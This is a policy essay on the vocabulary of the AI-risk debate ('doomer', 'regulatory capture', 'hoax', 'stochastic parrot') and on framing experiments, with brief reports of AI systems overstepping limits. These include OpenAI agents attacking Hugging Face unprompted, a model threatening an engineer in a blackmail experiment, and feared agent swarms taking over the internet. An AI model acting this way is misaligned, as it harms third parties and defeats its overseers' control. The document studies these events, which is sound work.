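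Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's taskforce, sat beside Lawrence and disagreed with him. He told peers that the computing power available to a model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion. He described a race "between companies and countries" and thought AI was underhyped. But some of his evidence weakens the case for racing. He said that OpenAI's GPT-3 was at first the only model of its scale, but that three years later there were more than 100. He expected about 10 models on the scale of GPT-4 within a year. On that record, whoever builds a model first has a short lead before many others catch up, and it would take an intelligence explosion to change that pattern.

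People who doubt that superintelligence would give anyone decisive power have little reason to ban it or race for it, and can turn to more familiar questions. Lawrence's main question was who would control the technology. He compared software engineers to ancient scribes, who had great power because few others could write, and warned that large companies might use safety fears to write rules that kept out competitors. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that attention to an "arms race" for larger models overlooked the many small developers adapting existing ones. Stability AI publishes models for others to use, so it would benefit if lawmakers agreed with him.

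The committee took a similar view in its report of February 2024. It considered existential risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade, and it urged the government to pay more attention to AI's opportunities and nearer dangers. Peers could reach that conclusion without sharing Lawrence's view of intelligence, since even someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 could agree with it.

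## The words used against the warnings

People who reject warnings of an AI catastrophe have brought their own terms into government. The main ones in Washington are "doomer", "regulatory capture" and "hoax", and all three make it look reasonable to let AI companies regulate themselves. Other critics, who worry more about the harm AI already does, call language models "stochastic parrots" and mostly want more regulation.

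### "Doomer"

In the 2000s, "doomer" meant someone who expected industrial society to collapse when oil ran short. In 2018, users of the forum 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a despairing young man. By 2023, AI researchers and investors were applying it to people who feared an AI catastrophe. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used it often. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman that November, the Economist described an industry split between "doomers" and "boomers".

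David Sacks took the word into the Trump administration. He is a venture capitalist and podcast host who became the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to him, reports that he left that post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. In August 2025, while still an adviser, he declared on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, sets out his reasons:

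- The leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another, so no single AI was running away from the rest.
- Open models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost.
- Many companies would build specialised applications, instead of one superintelligence doing everything.
- Models still needed people to give them context, check their output and set their goals.

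Close competition is good evidence against the old prediction that a single system would suddenly improve itself and leave everyone behind. It is weaker evidence against loss of control, because close competitors are the most tempted to skimp on safety. The claim about human oversight has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI that November on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors close to effective altruism. Lawmakers have good reason to ask who pays for their briefings, but Sacks also argued that this money had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83 per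 cent of Chinese respondents and only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports the same two figures, along with 40 per cent for Canada and 36 per cent for the Netherlands. An American publicity campaign is unlikely to explain Dutch opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors talk about.

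"Doomer" refers to a real group, people who think catastrophe is likely unless somebody intervenes, but the term has no clear boundary. Fortune (2026) explained the "doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity, which would include someone who expected only mass unemployment. The word is also applied to both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of advanced AI, and Dario Amodei, whose company sells it. A legislator who hears that doomers support a bill therefore doesn't know whether it would ban a technology or require a safety report.

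### From safety to security

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety regulation. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries supported. Vance's speech mostly announced a change that was already under way, since President Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight in January.

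Both countries soon took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced his government's change three days after the speech, and Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, followed on 3 June.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
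| New work | A team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office | Assessing foreign AI systems; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |
| Work dropped or played down | Bias and freedom of speech | Public safety and individual rights, as distinct from national security |
| Work kept | Testing leading models; research on loss of control | Voluntary testing agreements with companies; tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |

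Kyle said that the British institute's work "won't change". That was close to true of its work on alignment, but not of its work on bias. The institute launched the Alignment Project five months later, and its December 2025 report warned of an irreversible loss of control. The word "security" in the institute's new name describes this work poorly, because engineers generally use it for protection against an enemy and use "safety" for protection against accidents. A system that escapes control because of how its developer trained it is closer to an accident.

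The American change went deeper, because it gave a body that had studied risks the additional job of promoting an industry. Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Officials had dropped the alignment community's word "safety", but the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept some of the community's agenda. The plan called for CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, and recommended research on how to interpret and control AI.

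CAISI might yet become more powerful than the institute it replaced. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, commented on a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before companies release them. CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the agency's staff and equipment.

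### "Regulatory capture"

In economics, regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. George Stigler, who did most to develop the idea, argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps out new competitors. LeCun applied the term to AI in October 2023, when he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting it. He distinguished them from academics such as Yoshua Bengio, whose fears, he said, gave the lobbyists ammunition.

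In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* connects the accusation with the company's support for California's SB 53. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would benefit everyone, and compared them to labels on food and medicine. No other major AI company had publicly backed the bill, and OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with it". If the law had favored large companies, more of them would probably have supported it. Its heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

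The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Sacks warned against a "DMV for AI". The DMV, which licenses drivers and vehicles in many American states, is notorious for its queues. Sacks expected long waits for approval that would handicap the United States in competing with China. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that most people support licensing drivers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison raises a fair question about delay, but a DMV deals with millions of drivers, whereas an AI regulator might see a few dozen frontier models a year. The deadline in the CAISI proposal would also prevent a queue, though it would let some models through unexamined.

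Amodei told his critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. Whether this works depends on the threshold. In October 2026 Sacks objected to a bill Anthropic had drafted, which counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

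The arithmetic partly supports him. A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 7 million chip-hours, a tenth of the figure calculated earlier for SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that today, and more will be able to as chips improve. The objection is a reason to raise the threshold over time or add a revenue test like California's, rather than to have no bill.

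When Amodei published his plan for pacing AI development on 30 November, Sacks called that regulatory capture too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If the required audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August, and half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $40 million. Sacks added that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

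An exemption for small developers would spare start-ups the cost, but it would leave a gap in the rules. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. That gap was Governor Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. The difficulty Sacks found is real, whatever Amodei's motives are.

"Regulatory capture" is the most useful of the opponents' terms, because it prompts legislators to check who would gain from a rule. But it describes a motive, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, just as a locksmith can be right about the risk of burglary. The sensible response is to give less weight to the locksmith's word and more to crime figures. For AI, this means relying more on outside tests and witnesses with no financial stake, and asking whether a rule would be worth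 having if someone with nothing to gain had proposed it.

The same caution applies to Sacks. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. His firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he joined the White House. His background still gives him reasons to dislike rules that burden start-ups, though that doesn't make his arithmetic about fixed costs wrong.

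People who agree about regulatory capture can disagree about what to do next. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, a New Republic article (Noah, 2026), uses the charge to support regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not write. Sacks prefers to rely on product liability law, with no approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful, and the European Union's strict liability rules for software are due to apply from 9 December 2026. However, a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters.

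### "Hoax" and "panic"

On 14 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger's warnings, Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump has used the same word for climate change, the Russia investigation, his impeachments and the Epstein files. Calling AI risk a hoax therefore added it to a list, already familiar to his supporters, of things they believed hostile elites had made up.

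To call a warning a hoax is to accuse people of lying rather than of being wrong. Sacks had made similar suggestions. Basu reports that he and his co-hosts described the backlash as a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports his suggestion that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The available evidence suggests that the warnings were sincere. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic, a financial sacrifice that makes lying less likely. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, though companies can have financial reasons for such delays.

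Trump also made the warnings easier to dismiss by changing them. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him mocking the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Amodei's essay two days earlier was about software, not robots. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

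The president's argument also conflicts with his adviser's. Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which implies that the rules would leave the largest companies better off. The rules could not both bankrupt these companies and benefit them, so at least one of the two arguments fails.

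Trump's position was less fixed than the word "hoax" suggests. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that the day before the hoax posts, he warned against slowing AI down but did not oppose some guardrails. In his posts on 14 September, he even claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. In November he told *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and that "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that it was unclear how far this openness went. He now sounded as though there were risks to manage, but he had said much the same before the hoax posts. He also claimed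 that China had no such restrictions, but Kahn points out that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's.

The Pentagon had dismissed the September warnings before Trump did. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that they were little more than fear of data centres and change, expressed in well-crafted tweets. He cautioned against a "doom loop" of predictions about lost jobs and human extinction, a phrase about as close to Sacks's "doomer" as any other senior official has used. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Michael trusted competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government to reduce the risks. It also reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, that Anthropic had sued, and that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified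 AI work to other suppliers. Because of the lawsuit, the Pentagon is not a neutral judge of warnings from Anthropic's staff, though again this does not show that Michael was wrong.

### Critics who want existing law enforced

Sacks told CBS, "I think this is becoming a panic", and said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). At almost the same time, the American Prospect, a left-wing magazine, complained of "mass panic" for different reasons. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that panic is the worst setting for making good policy and that lawmakers should use existing laws. They object in particular to Amodei's suggestion that the largest AI companies be allowed to coordinate a slowdown. They call the companies' plan for a joint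 standards body "cartelization" and suspect that heavy spending, more than safety, may explain the wish to slow down.

This is a useful check on emergency legislation. Competition law already restricts agreements between rivals, and a legislator should be wary of relaxing it because those rivals say they are afraid. Existing law is less suited to the dangers the warnings describe. It mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and no general federal law requires a company to test a model before using it internally. The main American law against hacking targets a person who intentionally breaks into a computer, and it is hard to say who that person was when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

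Other critics object to treating language models as minds at all. In a 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they occur together in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". The paper was mainly about the energy used in training, the prejudices in text taken from the web, and readers who mistake fluent output for understanding. When the pause letter of March 2023 cited the paper, they replied that the letter ignored the real harms of existing AI, such as the exploitation of workers. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

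The parrot is a good corrective to the shoggoth and to Frankenstein's monster. It helps legislators see that a chatbot that says it is afraid may only be imitating something a person wrote, and it draws attention to the company that collected the text. As a guide to what AI can do, it is now badly out of date. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but nobody could have found it by repeating what others had written. A virus can kill people without understanding anything, and a model likewise doesn't need to understand what it is doing to do damage.

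Unlike "hoax", "stochastic parrot" supports regulation, namely rules on training data, discrimination and working conditions that would be worth discussing even if superintelligence were impossible. The term becomes misleading when somebody uses it to argue that AI can never be dangerous in other ways.

### Three stories about the future

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three main camps in the debate: people who fear extinction, "accelerationists" who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and critical scholars who concentrate on present injustice. It analyses one text for each camp, looking at the text's vision of the future, its view of society, the role it gives to science, and how far it presents people as able to change course.

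| Group | Text | Main fear | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligence kills or disempowers everyone | A global "off switch" for its development |
| Accelerationism | Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Stagnation and overregulation | Free markets and more technology |
| Critical scholarship | Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI entrenches existing inequality | Research led by affected communities, who may refuse to build a system |

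Andreessen is a venture capitalist, and Gebru founded DAIR after Google forced her out in a dispute over the parrots paper. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that Andreessen dismisses critics in his manifesto as "Luddites" or "communists" and connects their worries with Frankenstein and the *Terminator* films. Like calling them doomers, this characterizes the critics instead of answering their arguments.

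Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy, which leaves little room for other policies. They see the same determinism in government, for example in American orders that treated more computing power as more danger or described AI as a race that America must win.

The finding is plausible but rests on only three texts, which can't represent three movements. DAIR's text is about how to do research, while the others are about the fate of civilisation. "Deterministic" also seems too strong for a conditional warning. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die early is not claiming that an early death is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

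They recommend a pragmatic approach that judges policies by observable results and adjusts them as evidence comes in. This suits bias in hiring software, where an inspector can count who gets hired. Policies can't be adjusted after human extinction, so a pragmatist would have to learn about that risk from smaller events, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Calling the warnings a hoax makes it harder to justify collecting evidence from those events.

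## Experiments on whether wording changes policy preferences

Politicians who used the alignment community's words might have supported the same policies without them. Researchers can test whether wording affects policy preferences by giving similar people the same information in different words and comparing which policies they support. Psychologists have often done this with topics such as crime and elections. Far fewer studies concern AI, and hardly any involve legislators.

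### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiment, which Maas used to show the power of metaphor, is about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a paragraph about an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was "a virus infecting" it. The statistics were the same in both versions, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 a year. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools and less poverty.

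In the beast group, 74 per cent chose enforcement, compared with 56 per cent in the virus group. When asked which part of the text had influenced them most, only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor, while most named the statistics.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four variations online.

| How people met the words | Usable answers | Question | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
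|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several phrases in the text (the original) | 455 | What should Addison do? | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 246 | What should Addison do? | 71% | 54% |
| Not in the text; people gave a synonym for the word beforehand | 220 | What should Addison do? | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | 178 | Which of four topics would you investigate? | 40% | 22% |
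| One word in the last sentence | 172 | Which of four topics would you investigate? | 31% | 36% |

The words made a difference only when they described crime and came first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that people interpret later facts in light of an early metaphor. If so, the order of a briefing matters, and a witness who defines the problem at the start of a hearing has an advantage over one who speaks last. The metaphor also affected what people wanted to look up. This might prolong its effect, since somebody who reads about prisons will learn more about prisons than about schools.

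Majorities in both of the original groups favoured enforcement, but in one reanalysis only the beast group did. Many people in the second experiment had asked only for more police, so the researchers checked what they thought the police were for and reclassified those who meant prevention. Support for enforcement was then 59 per cent in the beast group and 37 per cent in the virus group, so a city council that followed the majority would have chosen differently depending on the metaphor.

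The gap between the two groups was also larger than the roughly 8-point gap between Republicans and everyone else. But Republicans' answers matched the metaphor they had read 49 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce, compared with 63 per cent for Democrats and independents.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect again when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, did not. The earlier experiments lacked a neutral version of the text and a record of what people thought before reading it, so Steen et al. added a version that began "Crime is a problem" and, in two of their four experiments, asked for people's views before and after reading. They also tried removing phrases such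 as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced either metaphor.

Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 for the beast metaphor, 1.09 for the virus metaphor and 1.10 for the neutral text. The three smaller experiments, each with about 250 people, also found no effect of metaphor, but the researchers calculated that these experiments had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect.

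Reading about rising crime seemed to change people's views, whichever version they read. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in a Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in an American one. Part of the increase may come from a change in the question, which was about large cities in general before the text and about one troubled city afterwards. Likewise, in political debate, hearing that AI might cause a catastrophe could affect people's views much more than whether the speaker calls AI a shoggoth, a superintelligence or a problem.

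In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, so researchers needed to check again which policies people associated with a beast or a virus. With updated categories, they found the effect in two new experiments and in Steen and colleagues' data. The new experiments are the better evidence, because reclassifying old answers gives researchers extra chances to find what they expect.

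Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave 115 students and graduates a translation of the original text. They report a successful replication, but the result depends on how they analysed the answers. They left out 30 answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, and tested for an effect only in the expected direction. When they scored the mixed answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

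During the coronavirus pandemic, researchers could test a metaphor that governments were using. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* found that describing the pandemic as a war had no overall effect, only effects in some groups of people. Such results need repeating, because a researcher who checks enough groups will usually find a difference in one of them by chance.

### Small effects and close votes

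Researchers often express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The original beast and virus result is roughly 0.5, but it compares two metaphors with each other, not a metaphor with plain language.

Typical effects are much smaller. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor: A Meta-Analysis*, from 2002, pooled earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.07 between the use of metaphor and a change in attitude (a *d* of about 0.14). Across 91 later experiments on political subjects, with nearly 35,000 participants, the average *d* was 0.11. It was 0.04 in experiments that changed only some metaphorical words and 0.22 in those that presented the whole subject through a comparison, for example by reporting an election as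 a contest of tactics. On these figures, swapping "superintelligence" for "advanced AI" in a speech would do very little, while treating AI policy throughout as a race with China might do more.

An effect of 0.11 would raise support for an evenly balanced proposal from 50 to about 54 per cent. If each of 101 legislators is equally likely to vote yes or no, a bill has an even chance of passing. If better wording raises each legislator's chance of voting yes to 54 per cent, the bill's chance of passing rises to about 80 per cent. A bill that starts with 30 per cent support would still almost certainly fail. This calculation assumes that legislators decide independently, but most follow their parties, so it exaggerates the effect in most votes. It applies best to free votes and to committees without a firm majority.

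The effect may also fade before anyone votes. Experimenters usually ask for opinions within minutes of showing people the wording, whereas a legislator may hear a briefing in January and vote in November, after opponents have described the subject in their own terms. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing, which includes choices of emphasis as well as metaphors. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but only small ones when people saw competing frames, as legislators do in a debate. A vote is a form of behaviour, and the effects on behaviour were negligible.

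### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on how people respond to stories about AI risk tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies from the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Most were American, and 1,500 were British. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, each participant saw five with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

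People who read headlines about catastrophe rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing one on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second study, those who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the critics, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would be expected to pass an uncorrected test by chance even if all were false. The larger third study found no such drop.

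These results count strongly against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a person can give two dangers a high rating, but a committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on facial recognition. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also note that the experiments leave open how institutions set their agendas. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition, but their article reports only the ratings of risks and benefits.

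### Other evidence on AI wording

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, raise concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on communication, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work, though no obvious interest in this particular answer. Their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely. ControlAI's statement won over many parliamentarians despite the word "extinction", but a message that does little to persuade the public may still work in a long meeting with time for questions.

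Polls that use the wording of the 2023 extinction statement measure whether people agree with it, not whether the wording changes their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two such polls. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in 2024 about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Neither poll shows how people would have answered if the statement had not mentioned nuclear war. The study's own survey, taken before and after a talk at Harvard, had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the speakers or the audience.

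There is less evidence on the effects of race and weapons metaphors. Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) says that calling AI a race emphasises speed over safety, but cites a conceptual argument rather than an experiment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars compare AI to nuclear technology, and finds that they often do so for purposes that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. It does not measure whether the comparison persuades anyone.

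*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military uses of it, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some respondents who call AI risky may mean only that it is important. Another possibility is that people who fear a powerful technology want their own side to have it, which was Lord Markham's position in the Lords. The finding suggests that alarm may not have the effect campaigners want, but the survey did not vary the wording, so it can't show that frightening people would increase their support for military AI.

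Words that make AI sound human are a separate concern, since officials now write about systems that "scheme" and "deceive". Freire and colleagues argue that even the grammar of "ChatGPT says" can encourage readers to imagine a speaker with intentions, though they do not claim that grammar alone causes this. In a 2024 experiment, Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human terms and some in mechanical ones. The human terms did not increase trust in the products overall, but the experiment did not measure support for laws. A more direct test of policy preferences would give people two accounts of the blackmail experiment, one in which the model "threatened" an engineer and one in which it "generated a threatening message", and ask whether the developer should be liable.

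### Emails to legislators

Experiments on the public may not predict legislation well. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on American policy, found that experts drove the AI agenda more than the public did. That may have changed in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's widely read warning.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others described only the think tank. The researchers sent them in late 2021 and recorded whether recipients clicked on the links, according to The Living Library. Stories attracted as much interest as expert information. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that emails emphasizing ethical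 harms engaged offices of both parties as much as emails emphasizing economic competition did.

The experiment was more realistic than a survey because the emails went to real offices and looked like ordinary correspondence. But a click shows interest, not agreement, and may have come from an office assistant. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT was released and did not test the alignment community's vocabulary.

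Researchers can also survey legislators directly, but few reply. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, obtained answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states for a study of partisanship. If researchers divide *N* people into two equal groups, the smallest effect they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

*d* = 5.6 / √*N*.

The smallest effect that a simple experiment could reliably detect is 0.49 with 129 legislators, about the size of the original beast and virus result, and 0.24 with all 535 members of Congress. Even an experiment on all of Congress would probably miss an effect of the average size. Researchers could improve the odds of detecting one by first asking members for their existing views. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has suitable questions, which members of the public answered before its experiment. These include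 how far AI needs regulation and whether their country should cooperate with others even if it loses some sovereignty.

### Counting words in the official record

No published study seems to count the alignment community's terms in parliamentary or congressional transcripts over time. Of the nearest studies, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tracks economic, geopolitical and ethical ways of presenting AI, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores documents by their goals, such as national security or civil rights. Stone's 49 categories of metaphor, derived from a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies, could help researchers classify comparisons consistently.

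For a simple count, researchers would fix a list of terms before looking at any results, then search for them in every debate and hearing since 2020 in, say, the British Parliament and the US Congress. The list could include "superintelligence", "loss of control", "existential risk", "paperclip", "p(doom)" and "doomer", with "deepfake" and "algorithmic bias" for comparison. They should report each term as a share of all speeches about AI. If speeches containing "superintelligence" rose from two to 40 while speeches about AI rose from 200 to 4,000, the term's share would have stayed at 1 per cent. They should also count separate speakers, because a few peers, such as Lord Fairfax, could account for much of the total.

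People would then have to read the passages. Two coders, working separately and without seeing the date or the speaker's party, could mark each use as endorsement, mockery, quotation or an unrelated meaning. The last category would catch "aligned" in its ordinary sense, as Josh Hawley used it. To check the coding, researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*o − *p*e) / (1 − *p*e),

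where *p*o is the share of passages on which the coders agree and *p*e is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 85 per cent and chance would give 40 per cent, kappa is 0.75, the same as for the coders in the first crime experiment. American texts after September 2026 would need special care, because President Trump's order made "super intelligence" the official name for AI in general.

A count of these terms would show how far they had spread and whether critics or supporters were using them, but not that they changed a policy. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* found that broad ethical statements in American AI policy documents often failed to lead to specific measures, and the same could easily be true of statements about extinction.

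### Votes and clauses

None of these experiments tests whether "alignment", "p(doom)", "loss of control" or the shoggoth metaphor changes which AI policies people support, and none measures how legislators vote. Some texts clearly contain borrowed words, such as the Bletchley phrase in the EU's AI Act, but nobody has shown that different wording would have changed a legal duty or the outcome of any vote on AI.

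A campaign group could test part of this by preparing two versions of the same briefing, one about "superintelligence" and one about "AI that nobody can switch off", and sending each lawmaker one at random. It could then compare how many in each group signed a statement, sponsored a bill or voted for it. With 140 lawmakers, about as many as ControlAI had briefed in Britain when it described its method, the experiment would probably detect only an effect of nearly 0.5 standard deviations or more.

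Drafts and the people who wrote them are a better source of evidence about individual clauses. Researchers could ask the people who narrowed California's definition of a critical safety incident whether anyone objected to the words "loss of control", or only to the cost of reporting.
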